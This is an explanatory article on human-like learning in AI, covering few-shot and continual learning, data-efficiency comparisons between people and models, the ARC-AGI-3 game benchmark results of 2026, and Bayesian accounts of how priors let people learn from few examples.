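# Human-like learning in AI: learning from few examples, learning after deployment, and what both mean for safety and reliability

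## What does it mean for a machine to learn like a human?

Research on human-like learning in artificial intelligence (AI) aims to build systems that learn new concepts and skills from little experience, as people do, and keep learning for as long as they are in use. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, whose 2017 article started the current research programme, used handwriting to illustrate how people learn more than machines do from less data. An adult who sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise other people's versions of it, tell it from similar-looking characters, break it into pen strokes and draw a new example. After seeing a few more characters, she can make up new ones in the same style. The standard collection of images for training machines to read digits has 6,000 examples of each digit. By 2012 the best networks trained on it misclassified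 only 0.2% of test images, close to human accuracy, but they could only sort images into ten classes.

### Models, weights and inputs

In AI, a *model* is a program that computes an output from an input, such as a label for a photograph or an answer to a question. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long sequences of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*, often billions of them, and *training* is the procedure that sets them. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. For a language model, the type of model behind ChatGPT, the examples are mostly stretches of text, and the right output is the next word or fragment of a word.

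Training normally stops at this point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users do not change a released model's weights. Developers may use feedback for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset. This produces a new version, which they can test before anyone relies on it.

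The *current input* changes from one use to the next. It includes everything the model works from when it computes an answer, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the space that holds this input. More ordinary software, called the *harness*, surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. An AI system is the model and harness together.

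### The vocabulary of learning

*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one pupil needs twenty worked examples to learn to solve linear equations and another needs two hundred, the first is ten times as sample-efficient. For school subjects, *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people, who learn from tens of examples, with neural networks that need tens of thousands.

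*Few-shot learning* is learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples. A widely used test of it is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Generalisation* means performing correctly on cases that were not among the training examples. A child who has met three dogs and correctly calls a fourth animal a dog has generalised. (If she says the same of a cow, she has overgeneralised.)

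*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. A coding assistant whose training ended in January meets such a shift in March, when programmers start using new libraries. *Robustness* is keeping performance under distribution shift, noise or deliberate attack. Lake and his co-authors discussed a network that had learned to play the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. They judged that changing the colour of the objects would ruin the network's play until somebody retrained it, whereas a human player would adjust at once.

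*Reliability* is performing correctly and consistently over many uses, rare cases included, and a good average can hide the lack of it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ARC, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They tried eight models whose weights anyone can download. The best got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, and all ten on only 23%. That is an odd pattern for a solver that has found the rule, since the same rule answers all ten. Faulty puzzles do not explain it: the researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and on 69% of them at least one model solved all ten grids. (The leading companies' closed models were not in the test, so the percentages say little about the best systems of 2026.)

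Finally, *continual learning* is learning from a stream of new experience, with lasting effect and without losing earlier abilities. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant whose weights shift a little each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The definition mentions earlier abilities because neural networks tend to lose them. Training on new material can overwrite what the network learned before, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

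### Where a system keeps what it has learned

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her company writes dates with the day first. That fact could end up in three places, and much of the argument about safety depends on which one a writer has in mind.

The correction may stay in the current input, where it affects every later answer in that conversation without changing the model's weights. This is called *in-context learning*. The effect ends when the session ends. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

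The harness may also write a note to *persistent memory*, meaning files or records that the system reads again in later sessions. The weights still do not change. The software adds the note to the current input the next time it seems relevant, and a note that the software fails to retrieve has no effect.

Further training may instead change the weights, so that the assistant puts the day first without any reminder in its input. If the developer uses the same weights for all customers, the assistant may also put the day first for people at other companies.

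The three also differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. A user can close a conversation, and an administrator can delete a harmful document from a memory store. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, a repair that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares to brain surgery.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, puts this into one formula. A system's answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, which consists of its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. In a frozen system with no memory, *z* never changes. The same question then has the same spread of possible answers for every user at any time, so a test before release describes what every user will get. Once *z* can change, the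 test describes a *snapshot*, the system as it was on the day of the test.

Researchers disagree on how much of this to call continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the term to all three places, including a single conversation. The Oxford group reserves it for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval. The definition given earlier falls between these because it includes stored notes, which have a lasting effect, but not a single conversation. Most engineering has also taken this middle course. Dorovatas and Aljundi (2026) observe that most work on adapting AI agents extends the context window or builds memory stores for a model that is assumed to be frozen.

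### The research programme

Lake and his co-authors also proposed a list of ingredients that human learners have and that the neural networks of 2017 mostly lacked. Some are present in infancy. *Intuitive physics* leads babies of about two months to expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. *Intuitive psychology* is the early grasp that other people have goals and beliefs. It lets someone who sees an expert Frostbite player avoid the birds conclude that the birds are dangerous.

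"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also describes ingredients that concern learning itself, which it treats as building *causal models*, or accounts of what produces the things we observe. Someone who looks at a written character infers the pen movements that made it, which is why she can also draw it. *Compositionality* means building new concepts from familiar parts. For example, a person can understand an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle as a combination of two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. *Learning to learn* means that earlier tasks make later, related ones quicker to pick up.

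A reviewer of "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, animals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. The article grants this and argues that machines should not start from scratch either, since people never do. This is a good reply, but if the human advantage comes from earlier experience, a machine with enough experience of its own might catch up without anyone building in physics or psychology. The article takes no position on whether its ingredients are inborn or learned. It was written before large language models, which come to each new task after training on an enormous body of text, made the question a practical one.

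Pat Langley's list starts from psychology rather than from the failings of networks. Langley (2022), in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, argues that machine learning began in close contact with research on human learning and then drifted into the statistical analysis of massive data sets. In a one-page version of the argument, Langley names six features that a human-like learner should show:

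- What it learns is modular, made up of separate mental elements.
- It can combine those elements as a task requires.
- It acquires them piecemeal, one at a time.
- It learns incrementally, processing one experience at a time while it performs.
- Existing knowledge guides how it interprets new experience.
- It learns each element rapidly, from a small number of cases.

Langley treats the last feature as a consequence of the three before it. People need few examples because they learn one thing at a time and build on what they already know. If that is right, learning from little data and learning continually are more like one problem than two, although engineers mostly work on them separately. Langley also points to programs that pass the test, such as Cobweb (1987), which builds up a classification as cases arrive. However, each of these programs handles only one kind of task, a much narrower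 range than a language model's.

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) compares human and machine learners on generalisation alone. It distinguishes three meanings of the word, which can refer to a process (forming a rule from examples), a product (the rule itself) or an operator (the rule as applied to new cases). Psychologists tend to study the process, while machine learning researchers mostly measure accuracy on new cases, so two people arguing about whether a system "generalises" may mean different things. In the paper's comparison, people are good at abstracting from a few examples, combining concepts, and coping with noise and distribution shift, while statistical learners are good at handling large and complex data efficiently and accurately.

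The main theories of machine generalisation assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, there are generally no guarantees. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method generalises better than any other if we average over every possible distribution and allow no prior knowledge. So a learner that succeeds with little data must start with a *prior*, the assumptions it holds before it sees the data. In people, the prior comes from evolution, experience or both.

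### Same results, same mechanism, same errors

"Human-like" can mean that a machine gets the same results as people, that it gets them by the same mechanism, or that it makes mistakes where people do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *human-level* performance, which means matching human accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which includes similar errors and uncertainty, and a system can have either without the other.

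Even comparing a machine's results with a person's is harder than it sounds. Ying and colleagues took nine published tests of social and commonsense judgement, each with one official answer per question, and asked 117 people a sample of the questions. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give, so a model with a perfect score on that test would not answer much like a person.

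The clearest evidence of a gap between results and mechanism comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which gave three AI models 480 simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3, which read the grids as tables of numbers, reached 77% accuracy in its best setting, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. But in a setting where o3 could also run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. For people the figure was about 7%, though nearly a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colours, sorted them by code number and returned the second. This gave the right answer, but the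 code numbers are arbitrary labels, so the rule could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

People might take such shortcuts too if they had to read tables of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked this, and the models they tested date from 2025. Their results with pictures are harder to explain by shortcuts because the gap was reversed, with o3 stating the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles but producing the right grid on only 29%.

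A machine's errors can also help show how it works inside. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives the example of two clocks that show the same time although one is digital and the other is not, so an observer needs more than the time to tell what is inside. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) adds two more kinds of evidence, the course that learning takes and which rules are easy to learn. By such measures, some machines resemble people. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses, written partly in English and partly in program code, and a statistical procedure revises them as evidence arrives. The system reproduced several human quirks, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess. Language models on their own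 either failed the tasks, made different errors from people or succeeded only with an exorbitant amount of computation.

Whether a machine should have human quirks depends on its job. Ying and colleagues remark that copying human errors may do harm in proving theorems. In joint work, though, a partner who reasons in familiar ways is easier to predict. Ilievski and colleagues hold that when people and machines work as a team, only their results need to match, not their processes. That seems right as long as the results do match. But in an example from VU Amsterdam's *Aligning generalisation between humans and machines* (2025), an AI system reports a type 1 tumour and the doctor diagnoses type 3. The two answers alone don't show who is wrong, so the doctor has to find out what the system based its answer on.

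## How much more data do machines need than people?

There are two ways to compare how much data people and machines need. One is to count everything a learner has taken in since birth or the start of training. The other is to give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar task and count how much experience each needs to master it. In 2026 the two methods began to give opposite results. Language models still read vastly more text than any person before they are useful, but the strongest models now need less practice than people do on the best-known test of unfamiliar tasks.

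### A lifetime of words

The usual figure for people is a rough one. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over sixteen waking hours a day and eighteen years, that makes some 210 million words. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives the total as about 200 million tokens. (A *token* is the unit in which a language model reads text, a word or a fragment of one. The count in tokens should be a little higher than the count in words, but the difference hardly matters here.)

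Patel's figure for leading models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

The two learners end up with different knowledge, so the ratio of their data is not quite a ratio of sample efficiencies. An eighteen-year-old knows a language or two and some school subjects. The model was trained on law, medicine and program code, in many languages, and can use a good deal of it. Some of the extra data goes toward that breadth, but the ratio does not show how much.

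Driving makes a fairer comparison, since person and machine learn the same skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even after adding the sixteen years she has spent watching things move, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours, so the estimate implies roughly 100 million to a billion hours of company data, but Patel gives no count to check this against. The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as practice, since leaving out the sixteen years would make it nearly five thousand times larger.

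The same question arises for language. People don't learn only from words. They also see, hear and touch things, and Patel accepts that all this might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The gap would then shrink to somewhere between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. (How many tokens an hour of eyesight is worth depends on how finely one chops up the picture, so nobody should lean on these numbers too hard.)

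Patel replies that people born blind or deaf miss much of this sensory stream and are no less intelligent. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies the missing data, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole doesn't matter, since blind people still hear and touch, and deaf people still see. The true ratio probably depends on how much of that experience substitutes for text, which nobody has measured. Even by the low estimate, a machine needs a hundred times as much data as a person.

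### Would bigger models close the gap?

Larger networks learn more from the same text. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel estimates that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, or weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models may need more data than people only because they are still too small.

A formula from 2022 allows a check. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and looked for a pattern in the results. Engineers call what they found the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built with its help:

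L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. The researchers chose A, B and the exponents a and b to fit their results.

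The penalties simply add up. More parameters shrink the size penalty and leave the data penalty where it was, so there must be a limit to how far size can stand in for data. To find it, start with a developer who has spent a fixed computing budget in the best possible way. The cost of training grows with N times D, so at a fixed budget 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters cut the size penalty by about a per cent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty by about b per cent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

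a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b.

Now give the developer unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow until it fills the whole of that total without making the model any worse. A smaller dataset D′ is enough if

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

and rearranging gives the saving:

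D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the DeepMind team's exponents, about a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. It does not depend on A, B or the size of the original model. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be twenty times the size Patel gives for today's models, and for that network the same formula gives a saving of only about 4.5.

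With an 8.5-fold saving, a machine that needed 100,000 times as much text as a person would still need nearly 12,000 times as much. The remaining gap falls to about twelvefold only if all of a person's sensory experience is counted as data, using the most generous estimate.

The assumption that most affects the arithmetic is that the developer started with the best split of compute between model size and training text. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, a model might be an eighth of the best size and trained on eight times as much text, using the same compute. Unlimited parameters would cut its data needs by a factor of about 140, though much of that reduction would only undo the developer's choice of a smaller model. A 100,000-fold gap would shrink to about 700-fold.

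The derivation also extrapolates the formula far beyond the models that the DeepMind team trained. It assumes that equal loss means equal ability, that all the training text is of the same kind and used only once, and that the training method doesn't change.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalysed the DeepMind results, found problems with the original fit, and estimated exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. These give bigger models a data saving of about sevenfold, slightly less than the original fit implied. Patel holds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true of both the original and revised exponents, but not of all possible values. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold.

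Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". This looks right for size alone, but different data or a different way of training might put machines on a better curve.

This inefficiency may not matter much commercially. It would be impractical to train a person who had to read every public code repository before she could write a program. But Patel points out that a company has to train a model on all that code only once, and can then spread the cost over billions of sessions.

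### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test that directly measures how much experience a trained model needs to master a new task. It consists of 135 small computer games. The older ARC puzzles show the solver a few worked examples, but these games show only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning.

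*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the design, lists the few things the games require players to understand already: objects persist and can collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test models that companies offer over the internet.

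The test measures experience in actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. For each level the model completes, the Foundation divides the human number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. A model that needs 20 actions scores 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because a model that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks.

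An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. A model that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than full marks on a level, but never more than 100% on a game. On the official leaderboard, the Foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the model with 100 actions would in practice get zero there.

The human numbers come from a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, which the Foundation describes in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each participant had one attempt at a game and had never seen it before. At launch, the standard for each level was the second-best player's performance. In April the Foundation replaced this with the median performance among players who finished the level, because a single lucky run could set the old standard. When the number of finishers is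 even, the Foundation uses the slower of the middle two.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

*Scores on the semi-private games, 2026*

| When | Model | Standard harness | Company's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
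| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, half a per cent. A model that finished only the tutorial level of every game, at human speed, would have scored a few per cent, so the models were getting almost nowhere. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation reviewed 160 replays from the two models and found three common kinds of failure. In one, labelled "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly identified the effect of a move but was wrong about how the game worked.

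The July figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes much of the model's difficulty to the Foundation's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with this harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised the history once it grew too long.

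The Foundation used a bare harness because it wanted to compare companies on equal terms and believed that a truly general system should not need special help with each new kind of task. It now reports figures for both this standard harness and the company's own, which it calls a provider adapter. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

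The Foundation's September results, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show how far this alone can change a score. They also compare action counts, which do not depend on the scoring formula. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The Foundation says it had expected even a model that could solve the games to need more exploration than a person.

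The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

Much smaller systems have also made substantial progress. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model and one graphics card, with no internet connection. The system saved both confirmed rules and discarded guesses in files and reread them later, but its weights did not change in response to the test games. Because Frieder built it for the contest, its score is weaker evidence of how well a general-purpose model copes with something new.

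### What a score of 100% means

The Foundation's slogan that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of about ten people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the Foundation's data for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two out of fourteen finished another. Over all 342 attempts at the public games, people finished 145 times, or 42%.

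The average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would get 48% on the public set. LessWrong user momom2, with help from Claude, estimated between 40% and 80% from the Foundation's graphs. If OpenAI is right, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could keep its reasoning, was already within ten points of the average tester in July, though the official scores made the gap look much larger.

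momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had picked its measure to get a striking result. The baseline is noisy, in momom2's view, because on some levels it may be close to the best possible play and on others nowhere near. Squaring then punishes anyone below the baseline, and the extra weight on hard levels makes it worse, so the score is most informative only near human performance.

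The complaint about squaring is partly fair, since a model that completed every level with three times as many actions as a human would score only 11%. But squaring can't explain last spring's scores. Because of the cut-off, any completed level earned at least 4%, so a model could average half a per cent only by leaving nearly all the later levels unfinished.

Changes to the test make the early scores harder to compare with the later ones. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that the Foundation republished fifteen of the games on the same day in April that it changed its scoring, so a difference in scores across that date could reflect the model, the games or the rules. The Foundation estimated that the new scoring raised scores by about half a percentage point. That is as much as the best model's entire score in March, but tiny compared with the rise between July and September.

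Scores on the public games deserve more suspicion than scores on the private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported its near-perfect score in July, when the best official result on the private games was 7.8%. The Foundation warns against reading much into public scores, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

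Keeping games private removes that shortcut, but a model may still have trained on similar material. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 one of its older puzzles as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though nobody had told it the colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC material in training. It also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, which would make new puzzles largely familiar to the model. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones to prevent this. Still, the September results don't rule out that Astra had practised on something similar, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model learned quickly or was already well prepared.

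With that reservation, the gap in experience on new tasks has largely closed on this test, but the gaps in training data and cost have not. Astra's 99.9% result cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The games are also small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and their designers meant people to finish each one within about twenty minutes. Professional skills take longer to learn, and in June Patel described how models are taught them, a process much less like human learning. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes for a single skill, even one like turning old documents into polished Word files, whereas an educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. The model may then attempt each exercise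 hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

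## Why can people learn from so few examples?

Psychologists have a precise account of how a prior helps someone learn from little data. The account is Bayesian, meaning that it uses a mathematical rule for how evidence should change beliefs. It explains how four examples can be enough to learn a concept, but not where people's priors come from. Researchers disagree about where priors come from and how much of the human advantage they can explain.

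### The number game

In the number game, a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few numbers that the program accepts, picked at random, and judges which others it would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tried this on eight people. Those who had seen only 16 were unsure about most other numbers, though they thought 8 was more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. Once they had seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted the powers of two and nothing else.

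Logic alone doesn't justify this. All four numbers are even, so the program might accept every even number, and the players never saw a number that it rejected. Bayes' rule shows why they could still be confident:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) · P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, meaning a set of numbers the program might accept, and X is the examples. P(h) is the prior, or how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the chance of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior*, P(h | X), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

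If the program picks its examples at random from a set of |h| numbers, each number has a 1/|h| chance of being picked, and n examples have a likelihood of (1/|h|)^n. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so the single example 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples that are all powers of two favour it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

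Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller sets the *size principle*. The model calculates the probability that a new number belongs to the same set as the examples by adding up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it. After one example, many hypotheses remain plausible, such as square numbers, multiples of four and "between 10 and 20", so the probabilities vary gradually from one number to another. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis dominates and the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest matching set.

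Word learning follows the same pattern. In another of Tenenbaum's experiments, people who saw three Dalmatians labelled "blickets" took the word to mean only Dalmatians, because three dogs picked at random would rarely all be the same breed.

### The hypotheses a learner never considers

The size principle alone can't explain people's guesses. The hypothesis "all powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four numbers that the players saw, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two" (the ratio is (6/4)^4). People ignore it because it seems absurd, which in Bayesian terms means that its prior is very low or zero.

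People can learn a set of numbers from a few examples largely because they rule out almost all the possible sets before they start. There are 2^100 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, or about 10^30. A learner that gave them all the same prior would, after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, rate 32 and 87 equally likely to be in the set, because for every set that contains 32 but not 87, there is another of the same size that contains 87 but not 32. It would have to find out about each of the 100 numbers separately. Tenenbaum's model considers only 5,083 sets, nearly all of them unbroken ranges such as "16 to 23". At best, 13 yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one of them.

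The model's list of hypotheses only approximates what people consider. For the examples 66 and 78, the size principle favours "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by about ten to one, but most people don't notice that both numbers are multiples of 6. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. The fine-tuned network favoured "even numbers" for this pair, as people do. On sets of examples it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgements, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers.

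*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, on the number game. The model hardly generalised from one example, but with four it matched the Bayesian model about as well as people did. Its answers looked most like those of a learner that uses the likelihood but no prior. Shown only the number 16, such a learner favours a program that accepts nothing else. The result illustrates the effect of a missing prior, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

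### Taking away what people know

If priors explain fast human learning, people should learn slowly when their priors don't apply. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simple computer game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player has to pick up a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders, jumping between platforms, and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. They changed how the game looked but kept the layout, rules and shortest route to the door the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

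| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
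| All these visual cues hidden at once | over 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helps. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but in the version with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Broader assumptions matter even more, especially that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of the visual cues, people moved about almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore be too low, since those who struggled most had the most reason to quit.

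The altered games were also more cluttered, which might have slowed any player. To check, the researchers ran a learning program with no knowledge of keys or ladders on a smaller game altered in similar ways. The program did not do significantly worse when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

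This is strong evidence that people depend on priors, but weaker evidence that priors explain the whole gap between people and machines. In a simpler game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Making the pictures meaningless reduced the human advantage only from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. But people could still use other knowledge, such as what arrow keys do and that things fall down. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

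Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, thirty people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Giving a program human-like assumptions

The opposite experiment is to add priors to a machine. Most reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards, start with no built-in knowledge of objects or goals. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing program called EMPA that starts with some of the assumptions people seem to have. Its built-in assumptions are that the world consists of objects of various types, that some of them move or chase others, that things happen when objects touch,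 and that a game ends when no objects of some type are left on the screen.

These assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games with ten types of object. EMPA treats them all as equally likely at first, so its advantage comes from the games its assumptions rule out. In principle, about 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one game among those that remain.

EMPA learns a game's rules by playing it. If the player's block touches a blue block and the blue block vanishes, EMPA rules out every description of the game in which blue blocks are walls. It then looks for two types of object it has never seen touch and plans a route to bring them together. Once it has a good description of the game, it tries out moves in a simulation and breaks winning into smaller goals, such as getting a key before going to a door.

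Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which everyone saw only coloured blocks. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few actions this took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds. A standard neural network for Atari games, which started from scratch, was more than a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than ten thousand times less efficient on 22. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA learned this after only a handful of touches.

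EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to work out what was on the screen, and its creators wrote its hypotheses in the same simple language that defines the games. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it's an open question whether the method would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well. EMPA uses ordinary Bayesian inference and search, so its success still shows that human-level efficiency in such games doesn't require an unknown learning algorithm. But because EMPA isn't a neural network, its success doesn't show that a neural network with the right prior would learn as fast.

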